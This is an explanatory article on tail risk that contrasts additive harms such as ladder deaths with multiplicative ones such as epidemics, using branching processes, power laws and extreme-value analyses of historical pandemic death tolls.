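# Tail Risks in Hyper-connected Systems: How Harms Multiply in Pandemics, Nuclear Escalation and AI

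## Additive and multiplicative harm

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a tail risk as a low-probability risk that can carry very large consequences. Some dangers carry no tail risk, even if they kill more people in an ordinary year than dangers that do. Much of the difference depends on whether one loss causes the next. An infection can cause many others, whereas a fall from a ladder rarely causes another fall.

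Ladders were the main source of 183 deaths at work in the United States in 2016, and of 156, 145, 171 and 161 in the next four years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal injuries from ladders down in 2020* (2022). The average is 163, and the worst year exceeded it by 12%. If the deaths were unrelated, the standard deviation of the yearly count should be about the square root of the average, or 13 deaths. For these five years it is between 14 and 15. Five years is a short record, but the counts look like those of unrelated accidents.

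Harm can multiply in an outbreak of Ebola disease, such as the one caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, because each patient can infect others. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo & Uganda* (2026) gives 2,124 confirmed cases and 828 deaths up to 15 July. Ten weeks later, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) put the totals at 7,890 and 3,799, and by 17 November WHO had counted 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths. Growth slowed in the autumn, from roughly 580 new cases a week to 470, so an outbreak need not keep accelerating. But nobody could have predicted the November total from the first few weeks the way one can estimate next year's ladder deaths from last year's.

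Ladder deaths are an additive harm because no loss causes or enlarges another, so the total is the sum of separate losses. With a multiplicative harm such as Ebola, each loss can cause or enlarge others, and the total can grow more than proportionally to the first shock.

Additive harm can be large. *Global, regional, and national time trends in falls and their predictions*, an analysis of worldwide health data, estimates that falls of every kind killed about 803,000 people in 2021, many times the toll of the Ebola outbreak. But additive harm cannot jump suddenly. Deaths from falls roughly doubled over the three decades from 1990 to 2021.

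Researchers argued publicly over this distinction during the COVID-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues calculated that in most of the hotbeds they studied, the average daily risk of dying from the disease for a person under 65 matched the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) rejected the figure, but its main objection would hold even if the figure were right. If a thousand more people than usual have died, the cause is almost certainly the disease rather than car accidents, because car accidents are not contagious. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) explains that a neighbour with COVID-19 raises your chance of catching it, while a neighbour who drowns does not change your chance of drowning.

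Even after this reply, Ioannidis's kind of number is useful to a person comparing risks to themselves per day or per mile. It is misleading when scaled up to a population, because it omits the people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, go further and argue that deaths from infectious disease cannot be compared at all with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. That is too strong for past deaths, since anyone can count both for a given year, but it is sound for forecasts, because a low count one year is good evidence about future deaths from ladders but poor evidence about future deaths from epidemics.

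*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) had earlier distinguished, in general terms, localized harm from harm that propagates and ends in irreversible, widespread damage, and it reserved the precautionary principle for the second kind. Its example of localized harm is a pedestrian who steps into the road at the wrong moment, a mistake that does not make other people step out too and may make them more careful. The distinction combines two properties, spread and irreversibility, that do not always occur together. Societies recover from seasonal influenza every year even though it spreads widely, and the loss of a species on a single island is permanent but local.

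### Tails and coupling

A distribution of event sizes assigns a probability to each size, and its tail is the part that covers the largest events. The tail is thin if very large events are so improbable that no single one can matter much to the total, and fat if they are common enough that the largest can dominate it. Human height has a thin tail and wealth a fat one. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) note in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* that nobody on record has been more than twice as tall as the average person, whereas several people are more than a million times richer than average. Heart attacks are a thin-tailed cause of death. Taleb, Read and colleagues observe that a single day cannot in practice account for 99% of a year's heart attacks.

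The total of many small, unrelated losses usually has a thin tail, because the high and low losses largely cancel. By the central limit theorem, the total comes close to a bell curve, on which extreme values are vanishingly rare. Connections between the losses can prevent this cancelling. Taleb, Read and colleagues write that the theorem does not apply once there is interdependence. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say only that interdependence can lead to fat tails. The weaker claim is correct, because versions of the theorem still hold when the dependence is weak or reaches only near neighbours.

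The strength of the connections in a system, called coupling, is how much and how quickly a change in one part forces a change in another. Speed matters because it determines how long people have to intervene. Hendrycks and Mazeika list loose coupling among the standard principles of safe design. They argue that it leaves time for readjustment and reduces the chance of a rapid cascade of failures, in which each one helps to cause the next.

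Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich did much to develop the idea that modern societies have endangered themselves by making their systems depend on one another. *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (Helbing, 2013) defines systemic risk as the risk of interdependent failures in a network, where a local fault can set off others and the size of the network largely determines the possible damage. Power, finance, supply chains and communications are all such networks, and each relies on the others. The World Economic Forum had called the result a "hyper-connected world", and Helbing named the risks of these networks of networks "hyper-risks".

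The same article simulates an infection spreading across a grid of 2,500 nodes, with a few long-distance links that represent air traffic. Infected nodes can infect their neighbours. Recovery costs money, and only healthy nodes bring money in. Once the infection has used up the budget, no node can recover and the infection spreads explosively. The simulation shows that such a collapse can happen with very simple parts, but it does not measure how close any real network is to one. Helbing would need that measurement to support his stronger suggestion that present trends may push human systems into a state where things inevitably get out of control.

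### One hundred ladders

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use a thought experiment to isolate the effect of connection. Suppose 100 ladders stand far enough apart that none can affect another, and each has a 1/10 probability of falling. On average, 10 fall. The probability that all of them fall is (1/10)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Picking one particular atom at random from all those in the known universe is about 10²⁰ times more likely.

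Now suppose the ladders are tied together. In the original version, the rope steadies them, so each ladder is less likely to fall, but all of them may fall at once. To change only one thing at a time, we assume instead that the rope leaves each ladder's chance of falling at exactly 1/10 and only makes them stand or fall together. There is then a 9/10 chance that no ladder falls and a 1/10 chance that all 100 do.

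| | Ladders apart | Ladders tied, individual chance unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of falls | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that none fall | about 1 in 38,000 | 9 in 10 |
| Chance that more than 20 fall | about 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that all 100 fall | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 10 |

The average stays put because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on each other: 100 ladders times 1/10 is 10 in both columns. The spread has no such protection. If *n* ladders each fall with probability *p*, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number of falls is

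$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With 100 ladders this comes to 9 when *ρ* is 0 and 900 when *ρ* is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1, which an inspector might easily miss, raises the variance to 98 and so triples the standard deviation. (The tied ladders do not have a fat tail in the strict sense, since no more than 100 can ever fall. Dependence pushes probability towards the end of the range, and the danger then depends on how far the range extends.)

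If the steadying rope in the original version cuts each ladder's chance of falling from 1/10 to 1/50, the average number of falls drops from 10 to 2, but all 100 ladders still fall together in one trial out of 50. Anyone who watches only a few dozen quiet trials will record a great improvement in safety. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam make the general point that interdependence can damp small fluctuations while raising the probability of catastrophic failure. Taleb, Read and colleagues interpret the 2008 financial crash similarly. In their account, the calm that began in the 1980s reassured people who relied on historical data, while financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another.

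Dependence alone, then, leaves the expected number of falls where it was and alters the tail. For the mean to rise, with each ladder's own weakness unchanged, one loss has to cause or enlarge another. Stand the ladders in a row. Each still slips by itself with probability 1/10, but a falling ladder now knocks over the next in line half the time. Well along the row, a ladder's chance *f* of falling satisfies

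$$f = 1 - 0.9\,(1 - 0.5f)$$

which gives *f* of about 0.18. The row loses 18 ladders on average instead of 10, and the other eight are falls that earlier falls brought about.

### Three routes to a very large total

The most familiar way for harm to reach a very large total is for one harm to cause the next. Infection spreads this way. The crowd disasters that Helbing describes also follow this pattern. Above a critical density, people press against each other, small movements build into waves, and someone stumbles and others fall over them, though nobody in the crowd means any harm. Because later losses result from earlier ones, preventing an early loss also prevents all those that would have followed from it.

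Losses can also do more harm together than they would separately, even if none of them causes another. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten falls from one metre, and one big stone does more damage than the same weight of pebbles thrown one after another. Taleb, Read and colleagues give both examples and argue that anything fragile that has lasted must respond this way. They also describe a coffee cup, which is undamaged by countless faint earth tremors but will shatter in one strong earthquake. If each tremor harmed the cup in proportion to the tremor's strength, the cup would have broken long ago.

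Hospitals behave rather like the cup. They cope up to a certain number of patients, and beyond it every patient's care suffers, including that of people who came in with something else. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo point to Lombardy and New York City in the spring of 2020, where COVID-19 patients displaced others, many of them potentially in critical condition. To illustrate the size of such an effect with the ladders, suppose a clinic can treat 20 injured people, and count one unit of harm for each injury it treats and three for each it cannot. With the ladders apart, the expected harm is barely more than 10 units, because more than 20 falls almost never happen. With the ladders tied, the average number of falls is still 10, but one time in ten all 100 people fall and the harm is 20 + 80 × 3 = 260 units, so the expected harm is 26. This counts as multiplicative harm, since each injury past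 the twentieth adds three units instead of one, and the total therefore grows faster than the number of falls.

Losses can also occur together without contagion or overload if they share a cause. Suppose the 100 ladders are no longer roped together, but all contain rivets from one batch, which has a 1/10 chance of being bad enough to bring down every ladder. The odds are exactly the same as for the tied ladders. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a defect, supplier or input. On its own, it is an additive harm, because no loss causes or enlarges another, yet there is still a 1/10 chance that all the ladders fall. An additive harm is therefore guaranteed to have a thin tail only if the losses are also independent.

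Each route needs a different remedy. Spacing the ladders further apart stops them from knocking each other over but doesn't fix bad rivets. The remedy for shared defects is variety. Helbing advises building a backup system on different principles from the main one, so that both don't fail for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, raise a similar worry about institutions that all depend on the same AI models. Real disasters often combine these routes. Taleb, Read and colleagues use the nineteenth-century potato famine to illustrate the danger of planting a single crop over large areas. The plants shared a weakness, but the blight also had to spread from field to field.

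### The multiplication sign in the risk formula

Risk analysts often write

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

and the formula can give the impression that every risk is multiplicative. Hazard here means how severe and how prevalent a source of danger is, exposure the extent to which people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability how susceptible they are to damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and add that the sign "merely indicates interaction". One of their examples is a car crash, where driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces the exposure and wearing a seatbelt reduces the vulnerability. Car crashes are about as additive as harms get, and the formula suits them well. It breaks a single risk into factors that people can act on, and leaves open whether one crash leads to another.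 Sienicki and Sienicki are wary of such products even as a summary: multiplying an AI system's capability, autonomy, access and so on into one universal figure would, in their view, hide differences between the ways in which harm could come about.

Deaths from ladder falls drop roughly in proportion to each worker's risk. Equipment that halved a worker's chance of dying in a fall from a ladder would save about 80 of the roughly 160 people who die this way at American workplaces each year. In an outbreak, a vaccine that halves each person's chance of catching a virus can reduce cases by far more than half, because preventing one infection also prevents those that would have followed from it.

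## How repeated multiplication produces extreme outcomes

A sum of many independent losses, such as a year's ladder deaths, stays close to its average, but a product of many independent factors does not. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and either doubles or halves on a fair coin flip at each of thirty steps. The median outcome is 1, since doublings and halvings are equally likely. But each step multiplies the expected value by ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25, so after thirty steps the expected value is 1.25³⁰, or about 808.

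Only 5% of runs finish above this mean. Runs with 24 or more doublings occur about once in 1,400 tries and finish at 262,144 or higher, and they supply 61% of the mean. Clark University's teaching page *Random multiplicative processes* uses the same example and warns that rare events determine the average of such a product, while the most likely outcomes tend to dominate a simulation of it. Anyone who simulates the thirty steps 100 times has a 93% chance of seeing no run with 24 or more doublings, and will probably estimate a mean that is far too low.

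*Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* shows that when random factors are multiplied together, the average of the product grows faster than its median. This holds for any distribution of factors that vary, not just for halving and doubling. Starting from 1, ten doublings in a row add 1,023 because each builds on a larger base, while ten halvings take away less than 1 because the base keeps shrinking.

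Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum. If the quantity starts at $x_0$ and the factors are $b_1, b_2, \ldots, b_m$, then

$$\log x_m = \log x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log b_i$$

The central limit theorem applies to the sum on the right, so the logarithm of the quantity approaches a bell curve and the quantity itself has a log-normal distribution. *Preparation and observation of jammed particles with power size distribution* (2024) repeats this derivation, which goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, for the fragments left by repeated fracturing. In the coin example, the base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings minus the number of halvings. Its standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5, so one standard deviation up or down means multiplying or dividing the quantity by about 45.

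The log-normal approximation is least accurate in the tails, which matter most for tail risk. According to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, the centre of the distribution becomes log-normal much faster than the tails do. A true log-normal distribution with the same median and spread of logarithms as the coin example would have a mean of about 1,350, two-thirds higher than the example's actual mean.

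A log-normal distribution can have a heavy tail. Taleb and colleagues plot a high-variance case in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. But a log-normal always has a finite mean, while a power law may not. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size cuts the chance of exceeding that size by the same factor. Under a log-normal, the factor grows with size, but so slowly that Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, likens the distribution to a power law with a gradually rising exponent. This similarity is one reason researchers disagree about which distribution describes deaths in past epidemics.

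### Growth that stops at a random time

Random growth over a fixed period gives a log-normal. If the period varies too, the result can be a power law, and the growth itself need not even be random. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, begin with the simplest version. A loss starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate *g*, so it reaches $e^{gt}$ by time *t*. Meanwhile there is a constant chance *s* per unit of time that something stops it, so the chance that it is still growing at time *t* is $e^{-st}$. To exceed a size *x*, the loss has to grow for longer than (ln *x*)/*g*. Hence

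$$P(X > x) = e^{-s(\ln x)/g} = x^{-s/g}$$

This is a power law with exponent α = *s*/*g*. Long runs become exponentially rarer, but the losses they produce become exponentially larger.

Small changes in either rate have large effects on the tail. If a loss grows at 10% a day and the chance of stopping it is 5% a day, α is 1/2 and one loss in 1,000 exceeds a million times its starting size. If the chance of stopping it rises to 10% a day, α is 1 and only one loss in a million grows that large. Halving the growth rate instead has the same effect. The mean final size is *s*/(*s* − *g*) times the starting size when the stopping rate *s* exceeds the growth rate *g*, and infinite otherwise.

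A snapshot of many growing things of different ages gives the same formula, even if nothing halts their growth. If the number of places with an outbreak grows at rate *s*, then at any moment the share of outbreaks older than *t* is $e^{-st}$, as if each had faced a constant risk of stopping. Blasius (2020), in *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, explains early COVID-19 counts this way. Across countries and across US counties, the counts followed a power law over five orders of magnitude, up to a cut-off. Blasius attributes the exponent to the ratio between the virus's growth from country to country and its growth within each country.

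Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19 cases*, tested the mechanism by measuring its parts separately. By 31 March 2020, 2,121 US counties had reported at least one case. Beare and Toda estimated how fast cases grew within counties and how long ago each county had reported its first case. From these two distributions they calculated a power-law exponent of 0.936. They also measured the exponent directly from the 6% of counties with the most cases and got 0.930. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since the measured one has a standard error of 0.081 and any prediction between about 0.77 and 1.09 would have agreed with it. They also checked the main assumption and found that a county's growth rate during March hardly depended on how many cases it already had.

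With an exponent below 1, the worst-hit counties accounted for a very large share of cases. Beare and Toda argue that an early start and a run of fast growth are enough to explain most of these counties, without looking for something unusual about each one. New York City may be an exception, because its count was well above what their model predicts.

### Branching processes

A branching process models how an outbreak grows from case to case and how a small one can die out by chance. It starts with one case, which causes a random number of others, each of which causes a random number in turn. All these numbers are independent and come from the same distribution, whose mean is the reproduction number *R*. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, recount that Francis Galton and Henry Watson devised the model in Victorian England to study how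 prominent families die out. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam used it for neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction, apparently without knowing of the earlier work.

If one generation has *z* cases, the next has *Rz* on average, so generation *t* has $R^t$ on average. When *R* is below 1, the expected total over all generations is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

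The expected total is 10 cases at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. The same small rise in *R* therefore adds far more cases when *R* is close to 1. Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a case, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

The distribution of totals depends on how the number of new cases varies. A common assumption is that each case meets many people and has the same small chance of infecting each, which leads to a Poisson distribution. The chance that a chain has exactly *n* cases, counting the first, is then

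$$P(S=n) = \frac{e^{-Rn}(Rn)^{n-1}}{n!}$$

and the chances of a large chain, in an unlimited population, are as follows.

| *R* | Expected total | Chance of more than 100 cases | Chance of more than 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than 1 in 10 billion | practically nil |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | practically nil |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | infinite | 8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | infinite | 80% | 80% |

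Epidemiologists also use such formulas in reverse, to estimate how a disease spreads from the sizes of transmission chains. Okada and Nishiura (2026) note in *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes* that many studies have done this, and that chain sizes are informative even when some transmissions went unobserved.

At *R* = 1, the formula for *P*(*S* = *n*) approaches $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,n^{3/2})$ for large *n*. Adding up the chances of all sizes above *n* gives

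$$P(S>n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

which is 0.008 when *n* is 10,000. This is a power law with α = 1/2. Corral and Font-Clos derive the corresponding result for a model in which each case can cause at most two others, and they report that the exponent is the same for every distribution of new cases with a finite variance. Below 1, the same power law holds only up to a certain size, beyond which the chances fall exponentially. That size is about 190 cases at *R* = 0.9 and about 20,000 at *R* = 0.99.

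Every chain at *R* = 1 eventually ends, and half have no more than two cases. The expected total is still infinite, because the expected number of cases is 1 in every generation. By the hundredth generation, about 98% of chains have died out, and the rest average about 50 current cases each. Where overload is the danger, as in hospitals, the peak number of simultaneous cases matters more than the total. Majumdar and Rosso (2025), in *Extreme value statistics in a continuous time branching process*, show that this peak also has a power-law tail at the threshold, where the chance of exceeding a level *L* falls only as 1/*L*, and an exponential tail below the threshold.

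Few real processes should sit exactly at the threshold by accident. Corral suggests one way an epidemic might end up there. Once deaths are numerous, societies intervene until *R* drops to about 1, and they may relax after that. A power law with exponent 1/2 could then appear among large epidemics even if their natural values of *R* differed widely. Corral calls the scenario highly idealized, and it requires the response to bring *R* close to 1 but not much lower, since an *R* of 0.5 would end the outbreak quickly.

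### The chance of take-off

Above the threshold, a chain may grow without limit, but it may also die out in its first few generations. Let *q* be the chance that it dies out. This happens only if every chain that the first case starts dies out too, which has probability $q^k$ if the first case infects *k* people. Averaging over a Poisson number of new cases gives

$$q = e^{-R(1-q)}$$

For *R* = 2 the solution is *q* = 0.20, so the chance of take-off is about 80%. The equation also has the solution *q* = 1, which led Watson to conclude, wrongly, that every family must eventually go extinct. The result holds in quite small populations. Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025), in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, simulated a disease with *R* = 2 among 512 susceptible people, and it died out in 20% of runs that began with one infected person. With two infected people, it died out in 4%, which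 is 20% of 20%.

The 80% figure depends on the Poisson assumption. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out as 1/*R*, which holds when the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution. This distribution is more variable than a Poisson with the same average, so more cases infect nobody, and the chance of take-off at *R* = 2 is only 50%. Superspreading lowers the chance further.

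When *R* is just above 1, an outbreak is still unlikely to take off. At *R* = 1.1, the chance is about 18% if the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. But the outbreaks that do take off abruptly become much larger. In simulations by Rapallo and colleagues with 10,000 people, one outbreak in ten exceeded 20 cases at *R* = 0.9, 61 at *R* = 1 and 1,701 at *R* = 1.1. The median outbreak had only one or two cases at all three values, so health officials who judged the danger by a typical outbreak would notice almost no change as *R* rose past 1.

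### Uncertainty about R

Early in an outbreak, nobody knows *R* exactly. If *R* is 2, the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases on average. Suppose instead that *R* is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, so the best guess is still 2. The tenth generation then has about 58 cases on average if *R* is 1.5 and 9,537 if it is 2.5. The overall average is about 4,800, nearly all of which comes from the higher value.

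This gap is large because cases multiply over many generations and the same unknown *R* applies in all of them. After only two generations, the uncertainty raises the expected number of cases from 4 to just 4.25. If a coin toss chose between 1.5 and 2.5 separately for each generation, the expected number in the tenth would again be 1,024, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. A mistaken belief about the disease itself is therefore a greater concern than week-to-week variation, because the error compounds for as long as the belief lasts.

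Taleb and colleagues state the general rule that errors in a disease's growth rate raise the expected number of deaths and fatten the tail. Suppose a quantity grows to $e^{rt}$ by time *t*, and the unknown rate *r* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The chance that the quantity exceeds *x* is then $x^{-\lambda/t}$. This is the random-stopping formula, except that the growth rate is random instead of the time. The exponent shrinks as *t* increases, so forecasts over longer periods have fatter tails. But the power law depends on letting *r* be arbitrarily large. When *R* can only be 1.5 or 2.5, uncertainty raises the average almost fivefold without creating a power law.

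Uncertainty about *R* also raises the expected number of cases when the average *R* is below the threshold of 1. If *R* is 0.9, one initial case leads to an expected total of 10 cases, including the first. If *R* is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the expected total is about 13. If it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the expected total is infinite.

Uncertainty about the reproduction number can lower the chance that an outbreak takes off. If the number is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, rather than known to be 2, the chance of take-off falls from 80% to 74%, because the reduction at 1.5 outweighs the gain at 2.5. A planner who cares only whether there will be an epidemic could therefore find the uncertain case slightly less worrying, even though it has almost five times as many expected cases in the tenth generation.

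### When growth runs out

All these formulas assume an endless supply of people to infect. After thirty-three doublings, a single case would become more cases than there are people in the world. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, just as a fire runs out of fuel and an attack on computers runs out of vulnerable machines.

The standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, shows how the slowdown happens. If a fraction *x* of people are still susceptible, each case causes *Rx* others on average instead of *R*. New infections stop increasing when *x* falls to 1/*R*. With *R* = 2, this happens when half the population has caught the disease. New infections then decline but continue, and if nobody intervenes, about 80% of people have caught the disease by the end. Faster-than-linear growth is therefore temporary, and Beare and Toda's data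 came from well within that phase, since fewer than 0.06% of Americans had a confirmed case at the time.

People usually change their behaviour before an outbreak runs out of people to infect. Rapallo and colleagues ran a more detailed model of COVID-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont, with 4,350 simulated people, two of them infected at the start. Without restrictions, outbreaks were either small or very large. Large outbreaks most often infected 56% of the population, and the largest in 5,000 runs infected 71%. With school closures and a lockdown on their actual dates, the largest outbreak infected 41%, and outbreaks of every smaller size also occurred.

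A ceiling on losses makes their average finite, but if the tail is fat enough, the average depends largely on how high the ceiling is. The loss that grows at 10% a day with a 5% daily chance of stopping averages about 200 times its starting size if it is capped at 10,000 times that size. With a cap of 100 million times, the average rises to about 20,000 times the starting size, although typical losses stay the same.

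Saturation also weakens the argument about uncertainty. In the simple model with *R* = 2, a single first case leads to 63% of the population being infected on average, counting the outbreaks that fizzle out. If *R* is instead equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, the average falls to 57%, because at the higher value few people are left to infect. The rule that Taleb and colleagues give is therefore reliable for the early phase of growth, but not for the final toll of an epidemic that runs its course. Near the threshold of *R* = 1, the rule holds for the final toll too. With *R* at exactly 1, an outbreak infects a negligible share of a large population on average, but if *R* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the expected share rises to about 5%.

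A process with *R* below 1 dies out before it reaches saturation. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) describes infections that spread too weakly between people to sustain themselves, among them Nipah virus and H5N1 avian influenza. Both diseases are frightening, but each chain of human cases dies out. If a disease with *R* = 0.5 were introduced a thousand separate times in a year, it would cause about 2,000 cases, with a standard deviation of only 63, so the total would be almost as predictable as the yearly number of ladder deaths.

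The protection lasts only while *R* stays below 1. In 2013, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also listed monkeypox virus among such infections, but in 2022 it spread from person to person through more than 100 countries.

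## What past pandemics and wars show about the largest events

Repeated multiplication can produce a fat tail, but we need historical data to tell whether pandemics and wars have one. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19 as it stood in April 2020. The median toll is 76,000 deaths and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths on the list, and the four deadliest epidemics account for 82%.

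Cirillo and Taleb analyse the list with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes, since the average sea level is little help with that. Its central result concerns events above a high threshold *u*. For a wide class of distributions, the amount *w* by which such events exceed *u* approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

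$$P(X - u > w \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi w}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here β sets the scale and ξ, the tail parameter, sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible size.

### Seventy-two epidemics

One of Cirillo and Taleb's tests requires no fitted curve. It tracks the largest event's share of the total as each new event is added. If the mean is finite, this share must eventually shrink towards zero. Over 72 years of American ladder deaths, the worst year would probably make up less than 2% of the total. The Black Death, eleventh on the list of epidemics, made up 65% of the deaths up to that point, and 61 later epidemics have only reduced its share to 39%. Cirillo and Taleb interpret this as a sign of an infinite mean.

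Cirillo and Taleb then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 or so epidemics that killed at least 200,000 people. They estimated ξ at 1.62 (α = 0.62), with a standard error of 0.52. The mean is finite if ξ is below 1, which is only a little more than one standard error below the estimate, and they concede in a footnote that more data could bring the estimate into that range. They add that the variance would still be infinite. This claim is better supported, because it requires only that ξ be at least 0.5, which is about two standard errors below the estimate.

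The true mean cannot be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. To respect this limit, Cirillo and Taleb transform each death toll *Y* before fitting the curve:

$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

*L* is the smallest toll they consider and *H* is the world population, 7.7 billion. The formula hardly changes tolls far below *H* but stretches those near it. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million, 7 billion deaths would become about 18 billion, and the death of the entire population would become infinity. An infinite mean is possible on this stretched scale, so they fit the power law there and convert the result back to real deaths.

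The corrected mean for epidemics above the threshold is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical sample. When smaller epidemics are included, the correction raises the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million. According to the fitted curve, epidemics deadlier than the Black Death account for more than four-fifths of the 20.1 million. The correction therefore depends mostly on a part of the curve where there are no observations.

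Death tolls from antiquity are often guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data, changing each toll by up to 20% in either direction. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in every copy. They then made another 10,000 copies, removing between one and seven epidemics at random from each, and again found a very fat tail.

### Corral's reanalysis

Corral found that a log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics well, while a power law fits only the 43 largest. For the 21 largest, a power law is sufficient and the log-normal fits no better. But when Corral simulated samples of 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal, a power law was typically sufficient for the largest events in those samples too.

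The simulations also weaken the argument based on the Black Death's share. A log-normal has a finite mean, but the largest event's share of the total still did not fall to zero in the simulated samples, and it does not in the real data either. Seventy-two events are too few for this test to distinguish the two distributions.

Corral's other evidence is that the fitted exponent α rises with the death threshold, as is typical of a log-normal distribution. It is 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, 0.45 for those with more than 360,000, and above 1 at the highest thresholds. Corral also objects that the usual estimator of ξ can only give positive values, so a positive result proves nothing. That is a fair criticism of one of Cirillo and Taleb's plots but not of their figure of 1.62, which comes from a generalized Pareto fit that allows ξ to be zero or negative.

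The gaps in the list may matter more than the choice of curve. The list contains only one event between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, the Black Death, but 11 from 2008 onwards. Corral easily found ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that are missing from it. Removing events at random cannot correct for these gaps. If medieval chroniclers mostly recorded the worst epidemics, every reduced copy of the list has the same bias as the original. Corral did get similar exponents from the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which are spread more evenly and exclude the Black Death, but the list may be just as incomplete for that period.

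A log-normal tail is not reassuring. COVID-19 had killed about a million people when Corral first submitted the article, which asks what final toll to expect from an epidemic that has got that far. The 18 epidemics on the list that did so killed 21 million people on average. The log-normal fit gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. (More than half of the log-normal figure comes from death tolls larger than the world's population, so this curve needs a ceiling too.)

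Under both readings, a few epidemics account for most of the deaths, and the average of past tolls does not reliably predict future ones. The smaller half of the list accounts for about 0.2% of the deaths, so a health ministry that prepares for the median epidemic is preparing for almost none of the harm. The infinite mean, the exact exponent and the figure of 20.1 million all depend on the power law. Neither reading is enough to estimate with confidence the probability of an epidemic worse than the Black Death.

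### How often extreme epidemics occur

The size distribution describes how bad an epidemic is likely to be once it has begun, but estimating the risk in a given year also requires knowing how often epidemics begin. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including both duration and death toll for 182. The dataset stops at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. The paper measures intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world population, which again has a power-law tail, with α = 0.71. This exponent is not strictly comparable with those for death tolls, because a slow epidemic can kill many people at a low intensity.

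Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensities has stayed the same since 1600, but let the number of epidemics per year vary as it did in the record. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. They estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic at least that intense has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%. They put the average wait for one at 181 years when the 1918 pandemic struck, and at 877 years given the rate of new epidemics from 2000 to 2019. A conventional calculation, which assumes a constant rate, gives 235 years.

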